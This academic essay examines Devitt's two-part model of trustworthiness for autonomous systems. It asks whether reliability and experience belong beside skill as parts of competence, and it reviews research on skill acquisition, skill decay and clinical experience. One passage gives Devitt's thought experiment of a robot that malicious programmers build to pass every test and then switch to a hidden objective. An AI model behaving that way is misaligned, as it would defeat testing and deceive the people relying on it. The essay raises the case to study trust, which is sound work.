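# Skill, experience and reliability as separate parts of trustworthiness, and how competence changes over time

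## Trust, trustworthiness and Devitt's two-part model

Trustworthiness is the property of a person, organisation or machine that makes trust in it well placed. Most accounts break it into parts. These nearly always include competence, meaning how well one can expect an agent to do a given task at a given time, and honesty or good will, under various names. Philosophers ask what trust is and when there are good grounds for it, while management researchers study it within and between firms. Engineers and psychologists came to the subject partly through accidents. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, describes a cruise ship whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for a day until it ran aground, and paper-mill operators who distrusted automatic controllers and rejected them.

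In *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, S. Kate Devitt (2018) drew on all these literatures to ask what would make an autonomous system deserve trust. She uses the term for robots, AI programs and other software that operate without human control and that learn and adapt, which makes their behaviour harder to predict over time. Her model has two parts, competence and integrity. Unusually, she then divides competence into skill, reliability and experience, so an agent can be skilled and experienced at a task but unreliable at a given moment.

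### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude in which the truster accepts being vulnerable to another agent and expects that agent to do what is needed. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter for the evening trust the babysitter, since they have a great deal to lose and are not watching. Reliance is a way of acting that succeeds only if the other person or thing performs. Someone who sets an alarm clock and goes to sleep relies on the clock but need not have any attitude towards it. Trustworthiness is a property of the other agent rather than the truster. A babysitter who will feed the child and stay awake is trustworthy for that evening even if the parents doubt her without good grounds.

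Researchers define trust in slightly different ways. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Colquitt, Scott and LePine, in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, call it an intention to accept vulnerability. Lee and See prefer "attitude" for a practical reason. On their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on. Anyone who measured trust by how often operators engaged the controller would wrongly classify this operator as distrustful.

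Conversely, people often rely on things they do not trust. Devitt observes that people who want a service accept its privacy policy even when they know it lets the company sell their data. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticise articles that measure programmers' trust in an AI assistant by the share of its suggestions they accept. Many developers adopt these tools despite distrusting their accuracy, so the acceptance rate must reflect something besides trust, such as time pressure.

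Predictability doesn't amount to trust either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff can predict this, so they keep bad news to themselves.

Trust can also be reasonable and still misplaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes justified trust, which has good evidence behind it, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy. To adapt an example from Baltes and colleagues, a manager whose trust rests on glowing but forged performance reports has justified trust that isn't well-grounded. Lee and See also consider the strength of trust, which they call calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Excessive trust leads people to misuse the machine, while too little leads them to leave it idle.

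Whether someone is trustworthy depends on the task and on who is trusting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Russell Hardin's formula, "A trusts B to do X". The task, X, matters because a good babysitter may be unable to fix a boiler. The philosopher Karen Jones shows why the truster, A, also matters by pointing to cases where two people count on the same person for incompatible things, so that being trustworthy to one means failing the other.

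Devitt reaches a similar view by calling trustworthiness a dispositional and relational property. Fragility is the standard example of a disposition, since a vase that breaks easily is fragile even while it sits safely on the shelf. Trustworthiness is relational because it comes from dealings between particular agents. A soldier who finishes basic training is trustworthy for a set range of activities with a particular group, and Devitt thinks anyone who wants to extend that verdict to other activities needs to argue for it. A machine that works well for native English speakers may fail among people who mix languages. At one point she considers the idea that the truster's subjective judgment establishes trustworthiness. Taken literally, that would make the babysitter untrustworthy the moment the parents doubted her, so it seems better to read the judgment as the way trusters find out whether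 someone is trustworthy.

### The model and where it came from

Devitt writes the model as

$$T = f(C, I)$$

where T is trust, C is competence and I is integrity. Competence consists of skill, reliability and experience; integrity consists of motives, honesty and character.

Devitt does not define the parts of competence one by one, but skill can be read as what an agent can do in good conditions, and experience as the amount, kind and recency of its past practice at the task. Reliability can be read as how consistently the agent delivers what its skill allows, across repetitions and changed conditions. Devitt extends reliability to include adaptability, as when a rescue dog copes with its first avalanche. She intends the three to vary independently, and her example is a skilled and experienced carpenter whose drinking has made him unreliable.

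Integrity covers whether the agent is trying its best, whether it is open about what it does, and whether its character inclines it to take responsibility for the result. None of this depends on being good at the job. Devitt uses HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of an agent with a fair amount of competence and no integrity.

The six parts come from management research, which Devitt thinks may be a better place to start than philosophy because it deals with systems as well as people. She cites four papers. One of these, *Competence- and Integrity-Based Trust in Interorganizational Relationships* (Connelly, Crook and colleagues, 2018), names the same six parts and opens with a firm that needs a partner to make widgets. Company A has made similar devices for years, cheaply and on time, but its leaders are accused of treating employees badly and being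 less than truthful with partners. Company B's leaders are honest and open, but it has never made anything like a widget and has a patchy manufacturing record. A single trust score would put both companies somewhere in the middle and hide the difference most important to the buyer, which is that the doubts about Company A concern its integrity and the doubts about Company B concern its competence.

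Connelly and colleagues pooled 150 samples covering 37,366 relationships between organisations. Competence-based and integrity-based trust were both associated with lower costs of running an established relationship. But competence-based trust was associated with higher costs of negotiating the contract, and integrity-based trust with lower ones. This is decent evidence for treating competence and integrity separately, at least between firms. It doesn't support dividing competence further, because the analysis treated competence-based trust as a whole.

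Devitt also changes the meaning of the term she borrows. For Connelly and colleagues, competence-based trust is an expectation that one firm holds about another. Devitt uses the same words for features of the person or robot, to answer the question of who or what is trustworthy. Her T can therefore mean either trustworthiness or trust. The formula f(C, I) gives the agent's trustworthiness if C and I stand for what the agent is really like, and trust if they stand for what the truster believes. The two values differ whenever the truster is misinformed. The formula also has no symbol for the task, although Devitt insists that trustworthiness depends on it. The natural fix is to read C as competence at one particular task.

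Devitt doesn't specify f, either its weights or its rule for combining the halves. If f adds them, Company B's honesty can make up for its never having built a widget, but if f multiplies them or takes the lower value, no amount of honesty can make up for a firm's inability to do the work. The closest she comes to describing f's shape is a separate conjecture that, with integrity held constant, trust rises with competence, peaks at roughly human level, and then falls as the machine's abilities exceed what people can understand. She has in mind the 2016 match in which the Go program AlphaGo played a move that its opponent, Lee Sedol, could not make sense of, though it turned out to be very strong. Devitt says this guess about people's attitudes needs testing.

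She is similarly modest about the whole model, which she calls just the beginning. A reviewer objected that reliability is a sign of competence and should not be a component of it. Devitt defends her choice but agrees that the model needs much more work.

### How two older models divide the same ground

Baltes and colleagues identify two models as especially influential in the psychology of trust. One, by Mayer and colleagues, divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. In Lee and See's summary, ability is the skills and competencies that let someone get results in a domain, benevolence is having intentions that align with the truster's, and integrity is sticking to principles the truster finds acceptable.

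For automation, Lee and See use performance (what the machine does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why someone built it). For an autopilot, performance is whether it holds its altitude, process is whether its algorithms suit the flying conditions, and purpose is whether the crew are using it for the kind of flying its designers intended.

| Devitt | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See |
|---|---|---|
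| Skill | Ability | Performance |
| Reliability | No separate place; closest to ability | Performance |
| Experience | No separate place; closest to ability | Performance, as past operation |
| Motives | Benevolence | Purpose |
| Honesty | Integrity | Process |
| Character | Integrity | Process |

Neither of the older models splits competence into three. Lee and See list reliability, predictability and ability under performance, along with the machine's history of operation, which is a record of results and not quite the same as practice. Devitt also uses "integrity" more broadly than Mayer and colleagues do, to cover the whole non-competence half, including motives, whereas they keep benevolence separate.

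The bottom rows of the table are the least precise. In a person, process means something like acting consistently on decent principles, while in a machine it means having suitable algorithms, which an engineer would probably count as competence.

Consistency has no settled place in models of trust. When Lee and See sorted terms from earlier studies into their own categories, they put "reliability" from one study under performance, but "consistency" and "predictability" from two others under process. Two managers could therefore agree that a contractor is erratic and disagree about whether this counts against his competence or his integrity. Devitt's model is at least clear on this point, because it places reliability under competence.

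Unlike Devitt's model, the older models include a characteristic of the truster. Mayer and colleagues include each person's general propensity to trust, and Colquitt and colleagues likewise keep propensity separate from both trust and trustworthiness. Two people who agree completely about an agent's competence and integrity may still trust it to different degrees, and f(C, I) as written cannot explain why.

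Dividing competence into three parts makes it easier to diagnose a failure and choose a remedy. If we treat competence as a single "ability", a botched job shows only that the agent had less of it than we thought. With three parts, we can ask whether the agent never had the skill, had gone too long without practice, or had the skill and the practice but was in no state to use them.

### Trusting machines or merely relying on them

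Many philosophers would object to Devitt's model even before considering competence, because they hold that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. When an alarm clock fails, its owner may be disappointed, but nobody has betrayed her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Annette Baier took the possibility of betrayal to be the mark of trust. She thought betrayal was possible because the truster was counting on the other's goodwill, which a clock does not have. Mayer and colleagues similarly limit their definition of trust to parties that the truster sees as acting with volition.

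The argument reached the newspapers when an expert group set up by the European Commission was about to publish guidelines for trustworthy AI. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, called the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and accused companies of using it as moral cover, or "ethics washing". Baltes and colleagues recount the episode and cite other writers who agree that the concept does not apply to AI systems, for instance because they have no emotions and cannot bear responsibility.

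The objection does not affect the competence half of the model. Philosophers of trust broadly agree that a trusted agent has to be able to do the task, and a machine can be good or bad at a task. They disagree about what else trust requires and whether a machine could have it. Lee and See mostly avoid this problem. They count automation among the agents a person can trust, and cite studies in which people respond socially to computers and in which people's measured trust partly explains whether they use a machine. These studies show that people trust machines, but Metzinger could accept that and reply that they are mistaken to do so.

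Devitt replies that integrity, meaning motives, honesty and character, may matter in the engineers, designers and company representatives behind a system but not be crucial for the system itself. If those people report its specifications honestly to regulators and other experts, users do not need signs of integrity from the machine. She also looks beyond the single machine and the single user because no one person can vouch for every part of a complicated system. An operator who checks the position and sensors of a survey drone may not know whether the map it produces is right. Trust therefore has to depend on regulators, manufacturers and operating teams.

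One of Devitt's thought experiments shows why the makers' integrity matters. Malicious programmers build a robot that passes every test and behaves perfectly for years, but they have set it to switch to a hidden objective in 2025. To discover this beforehand, people would have to investigate the programmers or read the code, because the robot's record would show no problems.

The reply is weak because an honest manufacturer can report only what it knows, and Devitt defines autonomous systems as ones that keep learning after they leave the factory, so the manufacturer may not know how they later behave. The reply also concedes much of the objection, since a driver who gets into the car because she trusts the company is only relying on the car itself.

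Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, defend the harder claim that the machine itself can be trustworthy. They think goodwill and virtue are too human a standard, because there is an obvious difference between a trustworthy and an untrustworthy self-driving car even if neither has a mind. In their view, being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and a machine gets its obligations from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions. Others come from history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping blood, which helps explain why hearts still exist. A knife gets its function of cutting from both its design and its history.

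Simion and Kelp give a system's historical function priority over its design when the two conflict. Suppose a cancer-diagnosis program cannot recognise the simplest tumours because its designers left that out. It runs as designed, so an account based only on design would have to rate it as trustworthy as a program that finds them. Simion and Kelp say it is malfunctioning, since spotting tumours is the reason such programs continue to exist. On their account, context also determines how strong the disposition must be and which tasks count, so a physician's patients and her hospital's stakeholders may be asking about different things when they ask whether she is trustworthy. Simion and Kelp use the same reasoning to decide which items belong on the usual lists of requirements for trustworthy AI. A credit-scoring system should probably explain its scores, since people need to know how to improve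 them, but a diagnostic system may need to explain much less to patients.

This account suits machines better than one based on goodwill, and it makes trustworthiness relative to a task without special pleading. It probably won't satisfy someone whose account of trust starts from betrayal, since a washing machine that breaks down also fails to meet the norms of its function, yet its owner feels only disappointed. New kinds of system raise another difficulty. Historical functions require a history of success, which the first diagnostic program of its kind would not have had. Its only obligations would have come from its designers, so if they had left out the simple tumours, the omission would not have made the program less trustworthy on this account.

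## Whether reliability is separate from skill and experience

Devitt's reviewer did not object to skill or experience, because both help to produce competence. A carpenter who learns to cut dovetail joints and then cuts them for ten years becomes a better carpenter. The reviewer thought reliability only indicates competence. Customers see that the carpenter's joints keep coming out right and infer that he knows his trade, much as a doctor infers a fever from a thermometer reading. On this view, reliability does not belong in a list with skill and experience because it no more causes competence than the reading causes the fever.

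Devitt concedes that reliability "is not an input" to competence, but holds that it is a property of a trustworthy system, not just a sign of one. She wants reliability to be able to vary independently of skill and experience, as it does in her example of a skilled and experienced carpenter. He is incompetent at time t_m because his divorce has led him to alcoholism and unreliable behaviour.

Calling reliability a property of the system does little to support her case, because the reviewer could agree and still call it an indicator. A patient's temperature, for example, is both a property of the patient and a sign of infection. The carpenter example is a better argument. His competence has changed while his skill and experience have stayed the same, so competence must depend on something else too.

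The example doesn't show that this something else is reliability, though. The reviewer could add sobriety to the list of things that produce competence and still treat reliability as a sign of competence. Or the reviewer could say that the man is still a competent carpenter who happens to be drunk. That would be a fair description if competence meant what someone can do in general, but Devitt's t_m suggests that she means how well one can expect him to do the job at that moment.

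### Cause, component or summary

Devitt's answer to the reviewer depends on what reliability is. If it is a cause of good work, then a carpenter's unreliability should explain why he botched a door. But calling him unreliable explains about as little as saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it is a sedative. The real explanation is that he had been drinking and his hands shook. In any case, Devitt gave up this reading when she agreed that reliability is not an input.

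Reliability could instead be a summary of outcomes, such as the share of jobs that went well. Suppose the carpenter did 950 of his first 1,000 jobs well, then started drinking and botched eight of the next ten. His lifetime success rate is still 94%, so by this measure he is highly reliable when Devitt needs him to be unreliable. His success rate over the last ten jobs is 20%, which is closer to what Devitt needs. But that figure already reflects his skill, since a worse carpenter in the same state might have botched all ten. Combining it with a score for skill would therefore count his skill twice.

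The remaining possibility is that reliability is a component of competence: how consistently the carpenter does work as good as his skill allows. How well we can expect him to do then depends partly on how good his good work is and partly on how likely he is to produce it. Reliability in this sense is a disposition, so he can be unreliable at a single moment, as he is at t_m, when he would botch most doors if he kept trying in that state. This gives Devitt a decent answer to the reviewer. He can agree that the record of botched doors is an indicator and add that it indicates the carpenter's reliability, which is part of his competence.

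Skill and reliability are not fully independent. Someone who can't hang a door at all can't hang doors consistently well. Practice also probably improves a carpenter's best work while reducing his bad days, so skill and reliability would usually rise together. The carpenter example shows only that skill and reliability can differ, which is all the dispute with the reviewer requires. Researchers have since measured gaps between the two in AI agents.

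Banu, in *Whom Do We Trust?*, separates reliability from competence. She holds that a trustworthy person must be competent, predictable and responsive to the truster's needs. She puts reliability under predictability, and the main evidence for it is whether someone tells the truth and keeps promises. The carpenter could therefore still be competent, but nobody should trust him with a door, because all three conditions are necessary. Devitt reaches the same practical verdict. But Banu is concerned with whether the carpenter turns up when he promised, while a model of competence has to deal mainly with how well he works once he is there. Devitt's phrase "unreliable behaviours" could cover both.

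Engineers usually define reliability relative to a set of conditions. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the degree to which a system consistently performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period. By that standard, a pump rated for clean water isn't unreliable just because it clogs with mud. If the specified conditions for the carpenter include being sober, he isn't unreliable either. Anyone assessing his reliability must first decide whether his own state is one of the conditions or part of what they are testing. Devitt's example works only if his state is part of what is being tested.

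### What the carpenter requires of the formula

Devitt leaves open how skill, experience and reliability combine, as she does with f, but the carpenter example rules out some possible rules. Suppose we score each from 0 to 1 and treat anyone below 0.5 as incompetent. The numbers and functions below are illustrative and do not come from Devitt. The three cases are the carpenter at t_m, a gifted newcomer who already works well and consistently, and someone who is fairly good in every respect.

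| | Skill | Experience | Reliability | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter at t_m | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Gifted newcomer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Fairly good all round | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.7 |

If the three scores are averaged, the carpenter counts as competent because his skill and experience make up for his drinking. He would score 0.6 even if his reliability fell to zero. He counts as not competent, as Devitt wants, only if the scores are combined by taking their product or minimum.

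Giving reliability more than four-sevenths of the total weight, or about 57%, could fix the average. At 60%, the carpenter's score drops to 0.48. But a perfectly steady person with no skill or experience would then score 0.6 and count as competent, which is absurd because steadiness is no substitute for knowing how to use a saw.

The product and the minimum have problems too. With the minimum, further training doesn't raise the carpenter's score until he stops drinking, which seems roughly right. But the same rule means that nobody's score rises unless their weakest quality improves. The product rises with every improvement, but it gives low scores to people who are fairly good at everything, and those scores would fall further if someone split competence into more parts.

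The newcomer is a more serious problem. All three functions give him the same score as the drunk carpenter, because they treat the variables alike. But he does good work nearly every time, and a customer who knew this would be happy to hire him. Experience should either have a much smaller weight or be left out of the formula.

If we leave experience out, we can give the other numbers a clearer meaning. Let s be the carpenter's chance of doing a job well when he is on form, u his chance when he is not, and r the share of the time he is on form. His overall chance of doing a job well is

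$$C = rs + (1-r)u$$

If s is 0.9, r is 0.2 and he never does a good job when off form, the result is 0.18, the product of r and s. If he still gets 30% of jobs right when off form, it rises to 0.42. So the product is the special case in which an agent never does a good job when off form. The formula also shows that the estimate depends on what the customer knows, which a single score for reliability hides. A customer who knows only that he drinks most days should expect a 0.42 chance of a good job, but one who can see that he is drunk this afternoon should expect 0.3.

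### Seat, shape and situation

The philosopher Ernest Sosa's term for the carpenter's state this afternoon is "shape". Sosa analyses knowledge as belief that is correct because of the believer's competence, and he needed an account of competence that also covered archers and drivers. Carter's *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust* quotes his example of driving. The seat of the competence, which Sosa also calls skill, is in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, and she keeps it while asleep or drunk. Shape means being awake, sober and alert. Situation covers things outside her, such as the lighting and road surface. Sosa calls the seat alone her innermost competence, and all three together her complete competence.

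We test for the innermost competence by asking whether someone would succeed reliably enough if she tried while in proper shape and properly situated. Carter illustrates this with Akira, a prosecutor who stands alert in a courtroom with all her documents and a strong case. He then imagines that someone has drugged an identical lawyer, taken her documents and locked her in the basement. She would certainly fail if she tried to prosecute now. But she still has the innermost competence, unlike a third person in the basement who wouldn't know how to proceed even if she were sober and upstairs with the documents.

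How reliable someone must be to count as competent depends on the task. Carter says a baseball hitter can be competent while hitting safely about 30% of the time, but someone who falls off a bicycle on more than half of her attempts can't ride one. The 0.5 threshold in the example above was therefore arbitrary, and a real threshold would have to come from the trade in question.

On Sosa's account, the carpenter at t_m keeps his innermost competence but lacks complete competence. This removes much of the dispute over whether he is "really" incompetent, since each side is right about one kind of competence. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling, in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, think that a drunk archer has not lost his skill, because he can shoot well again by sobering up, whereas acquiring the skill took him years of training.

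This test works well for one drunken afternoon but is harder to apply to alcoholism. Recovery may take months, and if the drinking left the carpenter with a permanent tremor, the damage would now be to the seat of his skill rather than to his shape. Ease of recovery is a matter of degree, so there may be no exact point at which damage to his shape becomes damage to the seat.

"Shape" is still the better word for what is wrong with the carpenter this afternoon. It corresponds to what *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* calls the agent's "overall intrinsic condition", and it suggests the remedy. It also separates two kinds of failure that Devitt groups together. She mentions a ship's compass that has become unreliable because nearby iron nails pull the needle away from north. The compass itself may be working properly, and the sailor should remove the nails.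 In Sosa's terms, the compass is in a bad situation, while the carpenter is in bad shape.

But shape doesn't cover everything that reliability does. Two carpenters might be equally skilled and experienced, and both sober this morning, though one of them drinks four days out of five. A customer who needs one door hung before lunch could hire either, since they are in the same shape today, but a customer with six weeks of work needs to know how often each man will be in good shape, which is a matter of reliability. Agents can also be erratic when nothing is wrong with them. As Carter notes, a basketball player may miss a free throw even when she is in good shape and every other prerequisite is met. A machine that gives a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next, with no change in its condition, has the same kind of problem. It makes sense to keep both terms, using "condition" or "shape"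 for the agent's state at a given time and "reliability" for how consistently the agent performs.

Sosa measures competence by its reliability. In an interview with Marshall (2016) for *The Virtue Epistemologists*, he said that skill, shape and situation determine the degree of complete competence, and that a less reliable competence is weaker. On this view, being competent is being disposed to succeed reliably enough, so reliability is more than the indicator the reviewer takes it to be. Reliability also fits awkwardly as the third item in Devitt's list, because it depends partly on a person's skill.

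Some inconsistency may not belong under competence. Psychologists who study work distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do, from typical performance, which is what they will do. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, gave 138 people an internet-search task and found that their motivation rose significantly under the maximum-performance condition. This suggests that part of the gap between someone's best and ordinary work comes from effort. Devitt puts trying one's best under integrity. A carpenter who botched doors out of laziness could have the same record as one who botched them because he was ill, but in her model the lazy carpenter's fault would be one of integrity. Neither a low reliability score nor the formula with r, s and u distinguishes the two cases.

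### Adaptability and redundancy

Devitt's further reason for thinking that reliability is more than skill and experience combined is that it also requires adaptability and redundancy.

She calls adaptability "a higher order reliability". Her rescue dog must dig in new ways to find someone under its first avalanche, so it has to change its behaviour to keep its results consistent. A factory robot that repeats one movement perfectly is consistent only in its behaviour, and it stops being reliable if somebody moves the workbench.

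This may not be a kind of reliability, since one could equally say that the dog has a broader skill. Sosa treats breadth and reliability as separate dimensions of a competence, and says an agent can gain one by giving up the other. An archer who shot only at targets a foot away would be very reliable, but the competence would not be impressive. Chance and colleagues also keep the two apart. They put adapting to new environments under robustness, together with overcoming adverse conditions, and give reliability its own category. This seems safer for measurement, since a high score under familiar conditions is poor evidence of how a machine will cope with an avalanche. If we follow Devitt and use one word for both, we must at least say what range of conditions a reliability score covers.

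Redundancy means building in more parts than the system needs, so a spare can take over when one fails. Devitt's examples are the Boeing 747, which she says has four engines but can fly on one, and the Space Shuttle, in which four identical computers formed a redundant set. If each of a plane's four engines independently had a 1% chance of failing on a flight, all four would fail on about one flight in 100 million.

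Real failures are often not independent. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes failures that cascade, where one part's failure causes another's, from failures with a common external cause. Contaminated fuel, for example, could stop every engine at once. If that happened on even one flight in 100,000, total engine failure would be about a thousand times more likely than the simple calculation gives. Downer (2009), in *When failure is an option*, the source Devitt cites for the 747, argues that ambiguities in regulators' reasoning about redundancy make predictions of its effects imperfect in practice. Yellman is more favourable to redundancy and thinks an earlier article overstated its pitfalls. Neither gives a reason to doubt that spare parts can help, but an engineer can't work out a system's reliability from the number of spares alone.

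Redundancy partly supports Devitt. Two aircraft can have identical engines with identical histories and still differ in reliability because one has more engines, so a system's reliability doesn't follow from the quality of its parts alone. But redundancy produces reliability, which is hard to reconcile with her statement that reliability itself is not an input. The most natural reading is that redundancy causes reliability, and reliability is a component of competence.

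When there is redundancy, we also have to be clear about which agent we are assessing. A building firm that employs a second carpenter to cover for the first one's bad days may be very reliable even though the first carpenter is not. A customer who hires the first carpenter directly, instead of through the firm, still risks getting him on a bad day.

### Two roles of experience

The reviewer listed experience among the causes of competence without noticing that it is also an indicator. Practice made the carpenter skilled, and strangers who have never seen his work also use it to guess that he is skilled. Banu gives the example of trusting a lawyer with 20 years of experience more than a recent graduate. A client who cannot judge legal skill directly has to rely on something she can easily find out, such as years in practice. Since something can be both a cause and a sign of competence, showing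 that reliability is a sign would not be enough to exclude it from the model.

Experience matters less as evidence of competence when better evidence is available. Suppose a customer has watched two carpenters hang a hundred doors each, and they did equally well. It would be odd to call one of them more competent at hanging those doors because he had been in the trade for 20 years and the other for two. His 20 years might still be evidence about jobs she hasn't seen, such as fitting a door into a warped frame in an old house. But she would be guessing about untested skill, and watching both men fit such a door would give her better evidence.

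Experience can also be a misleading sign of competence. Banu describes a colleague with a long record of completed projects who repeatedly fails to adapt her expertise to what the current project needs. She has the technical ability but lacks the judgment to apply it, and Banu counts that judgment as part of competence. Someone who looked only at her years of work and list of projects would overrate her.

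This explains the problem with the gifted newcomer in the table. His inexperience would be a good reason to doubt his skill if we didn't know how skilled he was, but we have already given him 0.9 for both skill and reliability, so we have no reason to mark him down for inexperience as well. A formula that adds a high score for experience also rewards the veteran twice for the same practice, because his 20 years helped produce his skill of 0.9.

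An apprentice carpenter needs years of practice to acquire his teacher's skill, but a manufacturer can copy a trained robot's software onto a second robot with the same body. The second robot can then do whatever the first does, with no experience of its own. If experience were a component of competence, the second robot would be less competent than the first even though they behaved identically. It seems better to treat experience as a source of skill, reliability and adaptability, and as evidence about them when we can't observe them directly. On that view, the reviewer was right that Devitt's list mixes different kinds of thing, but experience is the item that doesn't belong with the others.

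### Informal alternatives

To predict how someone will behave, it may be better to look at the causes of their behaviour than to score them on broad qualities. Kaj Sotala (2014) argues for this from his own experience in the blog post *Don’t trust people, trust their components*. He used to place people on a single scale of trustworthiness, but found that people near the top would sometimes let him down badly over something specific while remaining dependable in everything else. He now thinks about the "components" that produce behaviour, such as beliefs, habits, stress, blood sugar, a person's job and the weather.

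His example is a friend who agrees to bring him food when he is ill. The friend may like helping people, or he may be insecure and afraid to refuse. He also has to know where the shop is, have the time and not be too exhausted. Every component that the behaviour requires has to work, unless another set of components produces the same result. This is much closer to the product or the minimum of the components than to their mean, with a form of redundancy added. It also explains how someone can be dependable for years and then suddenly stop. Circumstances had kept the same components working until one of them failed.

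Sotala's approach suits the carpenter in some ways. It directs attention to his drinking and lets a customer keep hiring him for whatever he still does well. Sotala also observes that people tend to forget a failure once they have excused it, and so lose useful information. A customer may feel sorry for the carpenter because of his divorce, and be right not to blame him, but she should still expect the next door to be crooked.

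The disadvantage is that the number of components is unlimited, and an outsider can't see most of them. Sotala accepts that a kept promise doesn't reveal which components were responsible, and recommends spreading one's confidence over several possible explanations. That is sensible, but someone who follows this advice may still find the decisive component only after something has gone wrong. He also treats trust as a special case of predicting behaviour, so Devitt's division between competence and integrity matters less in his account. He lists both exhaustion and dishonesty as reasons why people break promises, although he agrees that they differ in how much blame they deserve and how widely they apply.

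Another informal proposal, from an internet forum, takes the opposite approach and avoids guessing about a person's inner state. Its four elements are visibility (whether the person and their actions can be seen), strain (the pressures on them), cost (who bears the burden when things get hard) and memory (the pattern over time). Strain is a useful addition, because someone who has worked well only in easy conditions has not yet shown much. Cost might also reveal a contractor who always finishes on time by leaving his mistakes for others to fix. But the proposal has no way to measure or combine these elements, and by design it leaves out the distinction between lacking a skill and being in no state to use it. Such a record would show a customer that the carpenter did bad work during his divorce and that other people bore the consequences, but not whether he still had the skill to hang a door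 when sober.

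## How human competence grows, fades and fails under stress

A person's competence at a task can change over years, as practice builds a skill and disuse weakens it, or overnight, after a few hours of missed sleep. Someone who has lost a skill (damage to the seat, in Sosa's terms) needs retraining, while someone who is exhausted (in bad shape) needs rest. Their results may look the same, which makes much of the research below hard to interpret.

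### Practice and disuse

Beginners improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Newell and Rosenbloom (1981), in *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice*, fitted this pattern with a power function for tasks as different as reading inverted text and making cigars. In its simplest form the function is

$$T_N = A + B N^{-\alpha}$$

where T_N is the time taken by the Nth attempt, A is the time that no amount of practice can remove, B is the time that practice can remove, and α sets how fast it disappears. Suppose a mechanic is learning to strip and clean a pump, and (to invent some numbers) A is 20 minutes, B is 40 minutes and α is 0.5. Her first attempt takes an hour, her fourth 40 minutes, her hundredth 24 minutes and her four-hundredth 22. Three extra attempts save the beginner 20 minutes, but 300 extra attempts save the practised mechanic only two.

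Psychologists dispute the exact shape of the learning curve. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000), in *The Power Law Repealed*, pointed out that the evidence for a power function came from averages over many learners. They found that an exponential function fitted better in 7,910 learning series from 475 individuals. In an exponential function, each attempt removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save. Averaging can hide this because fast learners stop improving early while slow ones continue, so the group's curve has a longer tail than any one person's. But both functions flatten, so a veteran's next year of practice should increase her speed much less than her first year did.

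Practice also makes people more consistent. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, predicted that the spread of a person's response times would shrink with practice along with the average, and his experiments supported the prediction. This lends some support to the guess that skill and reliability usually rise together, at least in quick laboratory tasks.

Skills fade when people stop using them. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. They measured the loss as the change in average performance divided by the standard deviation, which is the usual spread between people. The loss was almost zero immediately after training and about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then perform worse than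 about 92% of the group did right after training.

The loss depended on the task, with people keeping physical skills better than mental ones and speed better than accuracy. This is a problem for emergency procedures, which are often mental, need accuracy and are rarely used. But much of this research is on people who have only recently learned a task, so the losses are probably larger than they would be for someone who takes a year off after twenty years in a trade.

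People usually relearn a faded skill faster than they first learned it. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first forgetting curve in 1885, memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much time he saved when he relearned them. He saved about a third of the time after one day and about a fifth after a month, so most of the forgetting happened early. Bahrick (1984), in *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore*, tested 733 people on the Spanish they had learned at school and found that their knowledge declined for three to six years and then held steady for decades.

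Automation can cause skills to fall into disuse, because people no longer practise the work that a machine does for them. It can also deprive people of information. Devitt (2021), in *Cognitive factors that affect the adoption of autonomous agriculture*, argues that farmers learn a good deal about their land while driving a tractor or checking irrigation channels, and later use this knowledge to plan. A farmer who stays in the house while robots do these jobs might still know how to assess a field, but he would no longer be observing his own. Devitt presents this as a risk and offers no measurements of it. If she is right, retraining would be the wrong remedy, because the farmer would lack recent knowledge of the farm rather than skill.

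### What years of experience predict

*Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) found that doctors with more experience often performed worse, although people often treat years in a job as a measure of skill. The review covered 62 evaluations that compared doctors' age or years in practice with their medical knowledge, how well they followed standards for diagnosis and treatment, or what happened to their patients. In 32 of these, doctors with more years did worse on every outcome, and in another 13 they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Thirteen found no relationship, and only one found that more experienced doctors did better on every outcome.

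These results don't show that practice makes doctors worse, because most of the evaluations compared doctors of different ages at one time, and the older doctors had also trained earlier. Medical standards change, and a doctor who learned the standard treatment of 1975 and kept giving it would score badly in 2000 without having forgotten anything. Years in practice are also a poor measure of how often a doctor does a particular procedure. *Surgeon Volume and Operative Mortality in the United States* (Birkmeyer and colleagues, 2003) examined about 474,000 patients who had one of eight operations and found that, for all eight, patients of surgeons who did the operation more often were less likely to die. Some of this may be because good surgeons attract more referrals, but it suggests that a patient choosing a surgeon should ask how many of these operations the surgeon does each year before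 asking when she qualified.

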